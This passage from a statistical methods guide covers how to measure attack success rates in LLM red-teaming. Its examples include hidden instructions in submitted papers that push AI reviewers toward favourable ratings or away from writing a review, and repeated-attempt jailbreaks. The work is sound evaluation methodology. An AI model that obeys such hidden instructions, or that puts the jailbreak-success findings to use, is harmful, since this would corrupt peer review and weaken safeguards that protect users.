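- u_noise = share of L with r₂ > r₁

The excess, u_attack − u_noise, is the extra share of papers that rose under attack. Both rates are calculated from the same low initial ratings, so regression to the mean raises them equally on average and cancels out in the difference. In the thought experiment, the excess would be about zero for the noisy reviewer and 100 percentage points for the steady one.

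This takes few extra reviews when the base is small. Llama rated only 38 papers low across all three rounds, so 38 more reviews would have given a noise rate for each of its three results. The excess would still be imprecise with so few papers, because both rates have sampling error.

Subtraction also can't rescue a base that consists mostly of accidents. If 97% of the papers would rise anyway, even a perfect attack can add only three points. A better approach is to choose the base on one clean run and measure the change from another. The base is still L, but the starting point is now r₂:

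effect = (share of L with r_inj > r₂) − (share of L with r_inj < r₂)

If the attack does nothing, r_inj and r₂ are two more runs of the same reviewer, so rises and falls should balance on average. The second clean run also shows how many papers in L are still below 8. For the noisy reviewer, almost none would be, so the tester would know before running any attack that the base was worthless.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) re-analyses SkillsBench, a benchmark of whether extra instructions called "skills" help AI agents, using 1,202 test settings that each had at least two trials with the skill and two without. In settings chosen because the agent did very well without the skill, adding it seemed to lower the success rate by 16.1 points. On trials not used to choose the settings, the change was −0.5 points (95% interval −4.0 to +3.1). Nearly all of the apparent harm came from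 choosing settings where the trials without the skill had happened to go well.

Held-out trials can also confirm that part of an effect is real. In settings chosen because the skill appeared to hurt, the average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 in held-out trials, but the interval still excluded zero (−16.8 to −2.7). *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which compares versions of language models question by question, similarly found changes that regression to the mean can't explain. Questions with low starting accuracy mostly improved and those with high starting accuracy mostly got worse, as expected from regression. But there were more reliable improvements than chance would produce, and the subjects that got worse differed between the two model families.

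Single runs are especially unreliable for deciding which individual cases changed. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study that compared one answer from before an update with one from after it. This method wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged questions and missed 42% of those that had reliably changed. Repeating each run helps, but repeating runs on the same eight papers is not a substitute for testing more papers.

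The clean and attacked runs also have to use the same version of the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared earlier and later versions of AI reviewers on ICLR 2027 submissions. The share of papers rated on the accept side fell by 52 points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. If a provider switched versions between the clean and attacked runs, a change that large could hide an attack's effect or be mistaken for one. Li and colleagues list a dated version for each model, which makes a complete switch unlikely, but the safest design alternates clean and attacked requests over the same period.

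### When the judge makes mistakes

In a jailbreak test, noise can also come from the judge. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose that an attack fails on all eight cases and the judge has an FPR of 5%. The expected measured rate is 5%, but with eight cases the measured rate can only be a multiple of 12.5%. If the errors are independent, it will be 0% in 66% of studies, 12.5% in 28%, and 25% or more in the remaining 6%. One false positive also changes the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 0%–36.9% to 0.3%–52.7%, which appears to prove that the attack can work. With 298 failed cases, the same judge would produce about 15 false positives, and the measured rate would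 usually be fairly close to 5%.

Errors also distort comparisons if the judge understands one system's responses better than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally safe, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B. We can work out the error rates behind these figures:

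- System A: TPR 76%, FPR 16%, so the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%
- System B: TPR 90%, FPR 30%, so the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%

The judge misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each jailbreak. In a real example they cite, two kinds of judge often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

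### Correcting the measured rate

If the error rates are known, we can solve the formula for α. Epidemiologists call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

α̂ = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for system B, (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both equal 50%, as they should.

The same formula applies to noisy ratings. Here the judge is the rule "the rating rose", and its false-positive rate is u_noise, measured in the clean re-run. If the rule catches every real success, the corrected rate is (u_attack − u_noise)/(1 − u_noise), which is the attack's success rate among papers whose ratings would not have risen anyway.

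The correction works well for expected rates but can give absurd answers for a few cases. Here it is applied to eight cases, using the error rates for systems A and B:

| Successes the judge reports | Measured rate (%) | Corrected with A's error rates (%) | Corrected with B's error rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.0 | −26.7 | −50.0 |
| 1 of 8 | 12.5 | −5.8 | −29.2 |
| 3 of 8 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 12.5 |
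| 5 of 8 | 62.5 | 77.5 | 54.2 |
| 8 of 8 | 100.0 | 140.0 | 116.7 |

Testers can cut off the impossible values at 0% and 100%, but the estimate remains unstable because dividing by TPR − FPR also increases the standard error. When TPR − FPR is 0.6, each case shifts the estimate by 20.8 percentage points instead of 12.5.

The judge's error rates are also uncertain. If a tester checks the judge on 20 known failures and finds one false positive, the estimated FPR is 5%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. An FPR near the top of that range would produce an average of about two false positives in eight failed cases.

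### Using a few human labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a free software package that corrects AI judges' scores using a small sample of human ones. Its method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate estimates of TPR and FPR. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled cases)

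Suppose a judge reports a 30% success rate on 200 cases. People check 25 of them, chosen at random, and count seven successes where the judge counted nine. The judge's rate on those cases is eight points too high, so the corrected rate is 22%. The version of this correction in evalstats also gives the judge less weight when its scores predict the human ones poorly. The random choice matters because checking only the doubtful cases would give a misleading correction.

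Researchers often skip this step if a judge agrees well with people on a sample. Arawjo simulated that practice and found that it can produce false findings even when agreement is high. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a very consistent judge with a small bias gives precise but slightly wrong results, so the bias shows up as a statistically significant difference. For yes-or-no outcomes such as attack success, higher agreement reduced the false findings but didn't eliminate them.

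Arawjo tested the corrected methods in about 3.7 million simulated studies with no real difference, and false-positive rates stayed close to their target. The simulations covered many kinds of judge bias but assumed random labelling, and the results got worse when labelling was not random.

The labels go further when the judge is good. Their value is multiplied by about

1 / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

where n is the number of labelled cases, N is the number of all cases, and ρ is now the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. If people label 25 of 100 cases and ρ² is 0.4, the multiplier is 1.43, so the 25 labels are worth about 36. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use.

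None of this helps with a base of eight cases, because the package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases or 15 human labels. Its main function applies the correction only when there are at least 50 judged cases. Arawjo chose the limit of 15 partly because other researchers had found that the method performs poorly with very few labels, sometimes worse than ignoring the judge.

With eight cases, though, people can read all the responses themselves. An AI judge saves labour when there are thousands of responses, but almost none when there are eight. Human readers make mistakes too, so the tester should have at least two people read each response independently and publish the cases on which the readers disagree.

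## Repeated attempts, related cases and the number of independent observations

Repeated runs on the same case are not independent observations, and counting them as if they were can make the interval too narrow. Suppose a tester who can find only eight susceptible cases runs each one ten times, and the attack succeeds every time on three of them and never on the other five. Counting all 80 runs gives 30 successes and a Wilson interval of 27.7% to 48.5%, compared with 13.7% to 69.4% for three of eight. The interval is much narrower, although the nine extra runs of each case only repeated the result of the first.

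How much the repeats add depends on ρ, the correlation between two runs on the same case. Score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so that a single run has variance p(1 − p). Over m runs on one case, the total has m of these variances plus m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of runs. Each covariance is ρ times the variance, so

Var(total for one case) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

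If the runs were independent, the variance would be m × p(1 − p). The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and it measures how much the correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For n cases with m runs each,

effective sample size = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

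With eight cases, ten runs each and a within-case correlation (ρ) of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 80 runs carry about as much information as ten independent ones (80/8.2 = 9.8). If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16.0 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent would understate it as 5.6 points, and running each case only once would give 17.7.

| Runs on each of 8 cases | Total runs | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.2 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.8 |
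|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 80 | 28.6 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 800 | 38.5 | 10.0 |
| No limit | – | 40.0 | 10.0 |

With n cases and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same case, the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, however many times each case is run. Repeats average out random variation between runs, but not the variation due to which eight cases the tester happened to have. A tester who can do 80 runs and has 80 suitable cases should therefore run each case once.

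Repeats do give a better estimate for each case. Ten runs on each of eight papers, unlike a single run on each, can show whether three papers always rise and five never do, or whether all eight rise 37.5% of the time. A paper with a 37.5% chance of rising would give the same result ten times in a row less than 1% of the time, so if all eight papers did so, the tester could rule out the second possibility. Repeats also let the tester estimate ρ, which a single run per case does not.

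### A study with 26 papers and ten repeats

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind on AI reviewers. They took 26 papers that ICLR had rejected and hid one of five instructions in each. Exploit-1 and Exploit-2 asked for a favourable review. Detect-1 asked for look-alike Cyrillic letters and Detect-2 asked for a mention of an irrelevant theorem, either of which could later show that an AI had written the review. Ignore distracted the model from writing a review.

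An associate professor and three PhD students each supplied a request that a busy reviewer might type into a chatbot. Collu and colleagues tried every combination of paper, hidden instruction and request ten times on GPT-4o. They entered these 5,200 queries, plus 1,040 for the clean papers, by hand through the ordinary ChatGPT interface.

For the Detect and Ignore instructions, Collu and colleagues divided the number of successful reviews by the number of all reviews. Each rate for a single request is therefore based on 260 reviews, and each overall rate on 1,040, but both come from the same 26 papers. They also published the rates for each paper, so we can work out how much the reviews of one paper resemble each other. We calculated the last two columns below from those rates.

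| Hidden instruction | Reviewer's request | Reviews | Success rate (%) | Standard error if reviews were independent (points) | Standard error from the 26 papers' rates (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect-1 | First of four | 260 | 85.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 78 |
| Detect-2 | First of four | 260 | 28.1 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 75 |
| Detect-1 | All four | 1,040 | 78.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 394 |
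| Detect-2 | All four | 1,040 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 125 |

The effective sample sizes are well above 26 because the result depends only partly on which paper is used. The choice of paper matters more for Detect-2, whose success rate ranged from 3% on one paper to 80% on another. Collu and colleagues suggest that a stray theorem fits more naturally into a review of a theoretical paper, and the papers with the lowest and highest rates fit that explanation.

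The standard errors for all four requests also assume that those requests are the only ones of interest. Detect-2 succeeded 28%, 17%, 28% and 65% of the time with these requests. If they are treated as a sample of what reviewers might type, the spread between them alone gives a standard error of about 10 points, so the 1,040 reviews give only about as much precision as 20 independent ones. Adding papers would hardly reduce this error, so the study would need requests from more people.

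Ignore succeeded in all 1,040 reviews. If these were independent, the two-sided lower limit on its success rate would be 99.6%. But we cannot estimate ρ from a perfect score, because no two reviews disagreed. In the worst case, where the paper completely determines the result, the reviews amount to 26 independent observations, all successes, and the lower limit is 86.8%.

Several follow-up tests used only two of the papers. On Claude Sonnet 4, a version of Ignore succeeded in all 40 reviews of these papers. The lower confidence limit on the success rate is 91.2% if the 40 reviews are independent, but 15.8% if the outcome depends only on the paper, because there are then only two independent observations. The appropriate limit is presumably closer to 91.2%, since Ignore worked on every paper with GPT-4o, but the Claude reviews alone are not enough to confirm this.

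Collu and colleagues point out that they designed the two-paper tests after checking how much rates differed between papers. The rates hardly differed for Ignore, but for Detect-2 they differed so much that the average of two randomly chosen papers would typically differ from the average of all 26 by about 15 percentage points. The two papers they used had rates of 5% and 65%, which happen to average 35%, the same as the full set.

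These repeats were still useful for questions about individual papers. When Collu and colleagues placed the Detect-2 instruction on every page instead of only the first, its success rate on the first of the two papers rose from 5% to 80%, with 40 reviews in each condition. That is ample evidence of a change for that paper, but not of how large the change would be for others.

The results for the Exploit instructions don't depend on how we count the reviews. Exploit-1 raised the average rating from 7.93 to 9.79, and Collu and colleagues confirmed the increase with a t-test. Counting by paper leads to the same conclusion, because the average rating rose for all 26 papers. If an ineffective instruction were as likely to lower a paper's average as to raise it, all 26 would rise in about one in 67 million studies.

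### Clustered standard errors

The usual way to allow for related results is a clustered standard error. Miller (2024) recommended it for language model tests, and Bowyer and colleagues give the formula. Let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ȳ the overall rate, and N the total number of results. Then

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (y_i − ȳ)(y_j − ȳ)]

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results in the same group. A product is positive if both results are above the average or both are below it. If results within a group tend to agree, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

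For the eight papers with ten runs each, three of which always rise, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 5.4 points. Each paper that rises contributes 90 ordered pairs with a product of 0.625², and each of the others contributes 90 with a product of 0.375². These products sum to 168.75, which raises the standard error to 17.1 points once clustering is included, the same as the Wald formula gives for three of eight with no repeats.

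The correction therefore works as it should, but it has the same problems as the Wald interval. If all eight papers rise in all ten runs, every product is zero, so the standard error is zero too. With few groups, the formula also estimates the differences between groups from very little data.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this in simulations where questions came in groups, such as several questions about the same passage of text. In each simulated test, the model had an overall success rate θ, and each group t had its own rate drawn from a Beta distribution around it:

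θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The groups' rates vary more around θ when d is smaller. In this model, the correlation ρ between two questions in the same group is 1/(d + 1), which is 0.5 when d is 1. With few questions, the ordinary and clustered normal intervals both fell short of their stated coverage, as did the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume independent questions.

Only a Bayesian method that included the grouping had the right coverage at every size. It draws thousands of candidate pairs of θ and d from a prior, weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of successes in each group, and calculates the interval from the weighted values of θ. As in Bowyer and colleagues' simpler simulation, the method benefits from assuming the model that generated the data. They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for small grouped tests.

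### Shared templates, topics and attack texts

The design effect also applies to groups of different cases that have something in common, with m as the number of cases in each group. If the groups are large, even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. For example, if 300 papers come from three research topics with 100 papers each, and ρ within a topic is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95 and the 300 papers provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

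Some benchmarks group their cases in two ways at once. In *InjecAgent*, every case shares its user request with 61 others and its attacker instruction with 16 others. If the attacker instruction alone determined the result, there would be only 62 independent observations, one for each instruction, and if the user request alone did, there would be 17. The actual number depends on how much each affects the result, so a tester should group by both when calculating the standard error.

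All the cases in Li and colleagues' main test share one hidden instruction. The test therefore provides only one observation of how vulnerable a model is to hidden instructions in general, however many papers it uses. It also can't be used to estimate how much the result would vary between instructions, because that requires at least two instructions.

Collu and colleagues illustrate how large this variation can be. On the same two papers, they compared eight hidden instructions that all asked GPT-4o for a positive review. Five of the instructions came from real preprints, one came from an earlier study, and two were their own.

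| Hidden instruction | Average rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.81 |
| Five found in real preprints | 7.74 to 7.88 |
| 155-word instruction from an earlier study | 8.58 |
| Exploit-2 | 8.98 |
| Exploit-1 | 9.80 |

A tester who tried only one of the five hidden instructions from real preprints would have concluded that GPT-4o resists such instructions, while one who tried only Exploit-1 would have concluded that it has almost no resistance. Results also don't fully transfer to other models. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, Exploit-2 produced higher ratings than Exploit-1.

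Testers can't treat even a large set of instructions as a random sample of attacks, because attackers choose instructions that work. The average success rate over the set describes a careless attacker who picks an instruction at random. The highest rate in the set is more relevant to a determined attacker.

### Success within k attempts

An attacker who can try again cares less about the success rate of one attempt than about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt on a case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

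1 − (1 − p)^k

Repeated attempts can make success likely even when the chance per attempt is small. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

The rate for a whole benchmark is the average of this quantity over its cases, which isn't the same as the result of putting the average p into the formula. For example, suppose two invented benchmarks have 20 cases each. In benchmark A, an attack has a 5% chance of success per attempt on every case. In benchmark B, it has a 50% chance per attempt on two cases and never succeeds on the other 18.

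| Attempts per case | Benchmark A: success within k attempts (%) | Benchmark B: success within k attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 92.3 | 10.0 |

With one attempt per case, benchmarks A and B both have an expected success rate of 10%. With 50 attempts per case, attacks have succeeded at least once on nearly every case in A, while B is still at 10%. For any given average, the rate climbs fastest when all cases are equally vulnerable, so using the average p in the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts when vulnerability varies between cases.

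In benchmark B, two of the 20 cases determine the whole curve. If one of them had been immune, the curve would have levelled off at 5% instead of 10%. More attempts on the same cases would not reduce the uncertainty about how common vulnerable cases are outside the benchmark. The Wilson interval for two of 20 is 2.8% to 30.1% with either 50 or 50,000 attempts per case.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 supposedly harmful requests from the jailbreak study they re-examined, 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% with a single response. Its best jailbreak, with about 50 attempts per request, had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures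 aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of those jailbreaks did no better than repeating the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports success within k attempts also report the success rate from sending the plain request k times.

A second experiment, with 100 requests to Llama 2 models, varied the temperature and other settings that control randomness. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. As with benchmarks A and B, the difference came from how the chances of success were spread across requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests had a small chance instead of practically none, so more could eventually succeed even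 though the average barely changed.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% with a language model as judge and to 42% in an informal manual review. The study does not establish whether the extra successes come from a real weakness or from incoherent responses that the judge accepts.

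### Successes that don't repeat

A defender may instead want to know whether a successful attack works reliably. The chance that all k attempts on a case succeed is p^k. With ten attempts on a case where p is 50%, an attack has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time.

Regression to the mean also affects jailbreak prompts, so a prompt that an attacker keeps because it worked once will tend to do worse when used again. *The Great Pretender* opens with an example, a prompt that works in five of ten attempts although the method behind it has a published success rate of 80%. When the study required ten harmful verdicts in a row for a jailbreak to count, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the rate for one method, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%.

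The fall came entirely from the judge, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks stop working when repeated. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response, the rates with one verdict and with ten were identical. In the study's invented example, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and a judge labels each of the other three at random, so the success rate can be anything from 70% to 100%.

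The part of the study on how attacks are built gives better evidence of unreliable jailbreaks. Keeping a prompt only if it had succeeded ten times, instead of once, raised the share that later passed all ten verdicts by 12 to 30 percentage points. But the test set had only ten requests. The researchers repeated each attack with five random seeds, so the 50 results are related because they come from the same ten requests, and one request still accounts for ten percentage points in any single run.

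### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every case a thousand times is expensive, so it would be useful to predict the result from fewer attempts. The prediction depends on how p varies between cases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that it follows a Beta(α, β) distribution. They estimate α and β from the number of successes on each request and then calculate the success rate within N attempts, which for large N is approximately

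1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α controls how quickly the number of remaining requests falls with more attempts. When α is small, many requests have a success probability near zero, so extra attempts reduce that number slowly.

In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the average success rate for one attempt is 9%. It rises to 41% within ten attempts, 74% within 100 and 89% within 1,000. If every request had the same 9% chance per attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 100.

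Their preferred method starts from the rate measured after n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

rate within N attempts = 1 − (1 − rate within n attempts) × (n/N)^α

Using 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the attack success rate within 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks after one attempt may change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower success rate than another attack, ADV-LLM, after one attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth.

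The prediction is most sensitive to the cases with the least informative data. A request with a one in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, the same result as a request that can never succeed. But it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Because 100 attempts often can't separate these cases, the prediction relies on the Beta distribution's assumption about how success probabilities are distributed near zero. The good predictions suggest that this assumption was about right for the attacks tested.

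Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes. The uncertainty in both also depends on the number of requests. Their simulation had 159 requests. With only eight, α would be poorly known even after thousands of attempts on each request.

### Partial pooling, with Llama's three rounds

We can use the same Beta distribution to improve an estimate from very few cases by borrowing information from related groups. Llama-3.3-70B's counts for the three rounds were 20 of 20, 10 of 10 and 3 of 8. If we keep the rounds separate, the rate for the last one is 37.5%, but we ignore anything the other rounds might reveal about Llama. Combining them gives a single rate of 33 in 38, or 86.8%, which assumes that the rounds don't differ.

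A hierarchical model is a compromise. It gives each round its own success rate but assumes that all the rates come from a shared distribution, which it estimates from the data:

1. Assume that each round's true rate is a draw from Beta(α, β).
2. For a round with k successes among n papers, work out the probability of k given α and β. This is C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function.
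3. Multiply the probabilities for the three rounds and find the α and β that make the product largest.
4. Estimate each round's rate as (k + α)/(n + α + β).

The last step works as if each round had α + β extra papers, of which α rose. The extra papers move every estimate towards the shared average, and they affect a round with eight papers more than one with 20, which is why the method is called partial pooling.

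For Llama, the best fit has an α of about 0.65 and a β of about 0.12, so pooling adds the equivalent of less than one paper to each round's data. The pooling is this weak because the three rates are so far apart. The table compares this fit with stronger pooling, which adds the equivalent of five papers to each round.

| Pooling | Borrowed papers (α + β) | NeurIPS 2022, 20 of 20 (%) | ICLR 2023, 10 of 10 (%) | ICLR 2025, 3 of 8 (%) |
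|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.5 |
| Best fit | 0.77 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 41.6 |
| Stronger (α = 4.5, β = 0.5) | 5 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 57.7 |
| Complete | No limit | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

The data are strong evidence against complete pooling, which makes the three results about 500 times less probable than the best fit does. The evidence against borrowing five papers is weak, because that makes the results only about four times less probable. Three rounds are too few to determine how much to pool, so the estimate for ICLR 2025 could reasonably be 42% or 58%.

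A fully Bayesian model also puts a prior on the amount of pooling, so the interval reflects uncertainty about that amount. With three groups, this prior has a large influence. In the model that Bowyer and colleagues used for grouped questions, d corresponds to α + β, and their prior gives it less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5. Applied to Llama, that prior would favour weak pooling before any results are considered.

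Partial pooling works better with many groups. Under the first reviewer's request in *Publish to Perish*, Detect-2 succeeded in none of ten reviews for each of six of the 26 papers, and in eight of ten for each of two others. The spread between papers suggests that each paper's estimate should borrow about 2.6 reviews' worth of data from the rest. This moves the estimates from 0% to about 6% and from 80% to about 69%, which are more believable predictions for the next review of those papers.

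The greater danger is pooling groups that differ. Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect a higher rate in one round than in another. Here we have a reason, because GPT-4o-mini's rate, measured on far more papers, also fell sharply between ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Something about the later round probably made the instruction less effective. If so, pulling Llama's 37.5% towards its earlier 100% would move it further from the true rate.

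We could instead pool Llama with other models in the same round. Six of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and its mini version, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) had success rates between 7.3% and 74.5% at ICLR 2025, averaging 23%. Pooling with them would lower Llama's estimate instead of raising it. We can't tell from the eight papers which comparison group is right, so a tester who reports a pooled estimate should name the groups it uses and give the raw 3 of 8 beside it.

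## Comparing models, attacks and defences

At ICLR 2025, the hidden instruction raised three of Llama-3.3-70B's eight low ratings (37.5%) and 46 of GPT-4o-mini's 178 (25.8%). Llama's rate is 12 points higher, but chance affects both rates. If the two sets of results are independent, their variances add up, so the standard error of the difference is

SE_difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard errors are 17.1 points for Llama and 3.3 for GPT-4o-mini, so the standard error of the difference is 17.4 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from Llama's rate, which is measured on fewer susceptible cases.

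### Fisher's exact test and Newcombe's interval

A significance test starts by assuming that the two true rates are equal. Its p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

Fisher's exact test suits small counts such as Llama's in the two ICLR rounds. Ten of ten low ratings rose in 2023 and three of eight in 2025, so the five papers whose ratings did not rise were all from 2025. If the round made no difference, any five of the 18 papers were equally likely to be the ones whose ratings did not rise. There are 8,568 ways to choose five papers from 18, and 56 of them take all five from 2025. The probability that all five would be from 2025 by chance is therefore 56/8,568, or 0.0065.

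In general, for k₁ successes among n₁ cases and k₂ among n₂, the probability of the observed split is

C(n₁, k₁) × C(n₂, k₂) / C(n₁ + n₂, k₁ + k₂)

The two-sided p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all splits of the same total that are no more likely than the observed one. Only the observed split counts here, because even the opposite extreme, with all five in 2023, has a probability of 2.9%. So p is about 0.007.

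A p-value doesn't give the size of the difference. For that, Newcombe proposed an interval in 1998 that combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. If d is the observed difference p̂₁ − p̂₂, and the Wilson intervals run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the limits are

- Lower: d − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)
- Upper: d + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

| Comparison | Counts | Difference (points) | Newcombe 95% interval (points) | Fisher's p |
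|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B against GPT-4o-mini, ICLR 2025 | 3/8 and 46/178 | 11.7 | −13.1 to 44.1 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ICLR 2023 against ICLR 2025 | 10/10 and 3/8 | 62.5 | 20.2 to 86.3 | 0.007 |

The first difference can't be distinguished from zero, because Llama's true rate could be anywhere from 13 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's to 44 points higher. Testing GPT-4o-mini on more papers would barely narrow this range. Even if we knew its true rate was exactly 25.8%, the interval would still run from −12.2 to 43.6 points.

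The second comparison shows that even a small number of susceptible cases can support a claim if the difference is large enough. The size of the difference is still very uncertain, and could be 20 points or 86.

Neither calculation corrects for the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues raise, since each rate still covers a different set of papers.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models tested independently. With few questions, the normal-approximation interval for the difference contained the true value far less often than it should. Intervals for the odds ratio (one model's odds of success divided by the other's) based on Fisher's test were too wide. Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's interval as a better non-Bayesian method but consider it harder to implement. This seems a minor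 obstacle, since the formula can be computed in a spreadsheet.

The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model's rate is higher than another's. With uniform priors, Llama's rate at ICLR 2025 has a Beta(4, 6) posterior and GPT-4o-mini's has a Beta(47, 133) posterior. If we draw many pairs of rates from these, Llama's is higher in about 81% of them. This is some evidence that Llama is more vulnerable on its own base, but there is still a nearly one in five chance that its rate is lower.

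### Overlapping intervals don't show that rates are equal

Readers often compare two published rates by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, which can miss a significant difference. Llama's Clopper–Pearson intervals are 69.2% to 100% for ICLR 2023 and 8.5% to 75.5% for ICLR 2025. They overlap by about six percentage points, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.007.

Two 95% Wald intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant at the 5% level. The intervals are separate only if the difference exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), but the difference is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²). When the standard errors are equal, the first threshold is 41% higher and corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, explains that separate 95% intervals imply p below 0.05, but overlapping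 intervals don't imply p above 0.05. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the belief that overlap rules out a significant difference among common misreadings.

A non-significant difference between two success rates doesn't show that they are equal. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set AI agents against each other in 23 hacking contests, with two teams in each. Agents broke into the opposing machine in 13 of 46 cases (28.3%) and patched their own without disrupting its service in 11 (23.9%). The difference was not significant, and they say that the defensive advantage they had found under a looser definition "disappears". But the Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −13 to 22 percentage points, so either attack or defence could have a sizeable advantage.

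### The same papers under two conditions

In a side experiment on Gemini-3-Flash, Li and colleagues ran different versions of the attack on the same ICLR 2023 papers. The share of low ratings that rose was 58.2% with the instruction included once and 46.8% with three repetitions. The reconstructed counts are 46 and 37 of 79 papers. If the two results are treated as independent groups, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.20, and the Newcombe interval for the difference is −4 to 26 percentage points.

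That isn't the best analysis, because each paper went through both conditions. McNemar's test uses the pairing. Let b be the number of papers that rose only in the first condition and c the number that rose only in the second. Papers with the same result in both conditions say nothing about which is stronger, so the test leaves them out. If the conditions are equally strong, each remaining paper is equally likely to count towards b or c, like a coin toss. For large counts, the test statistic is

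χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

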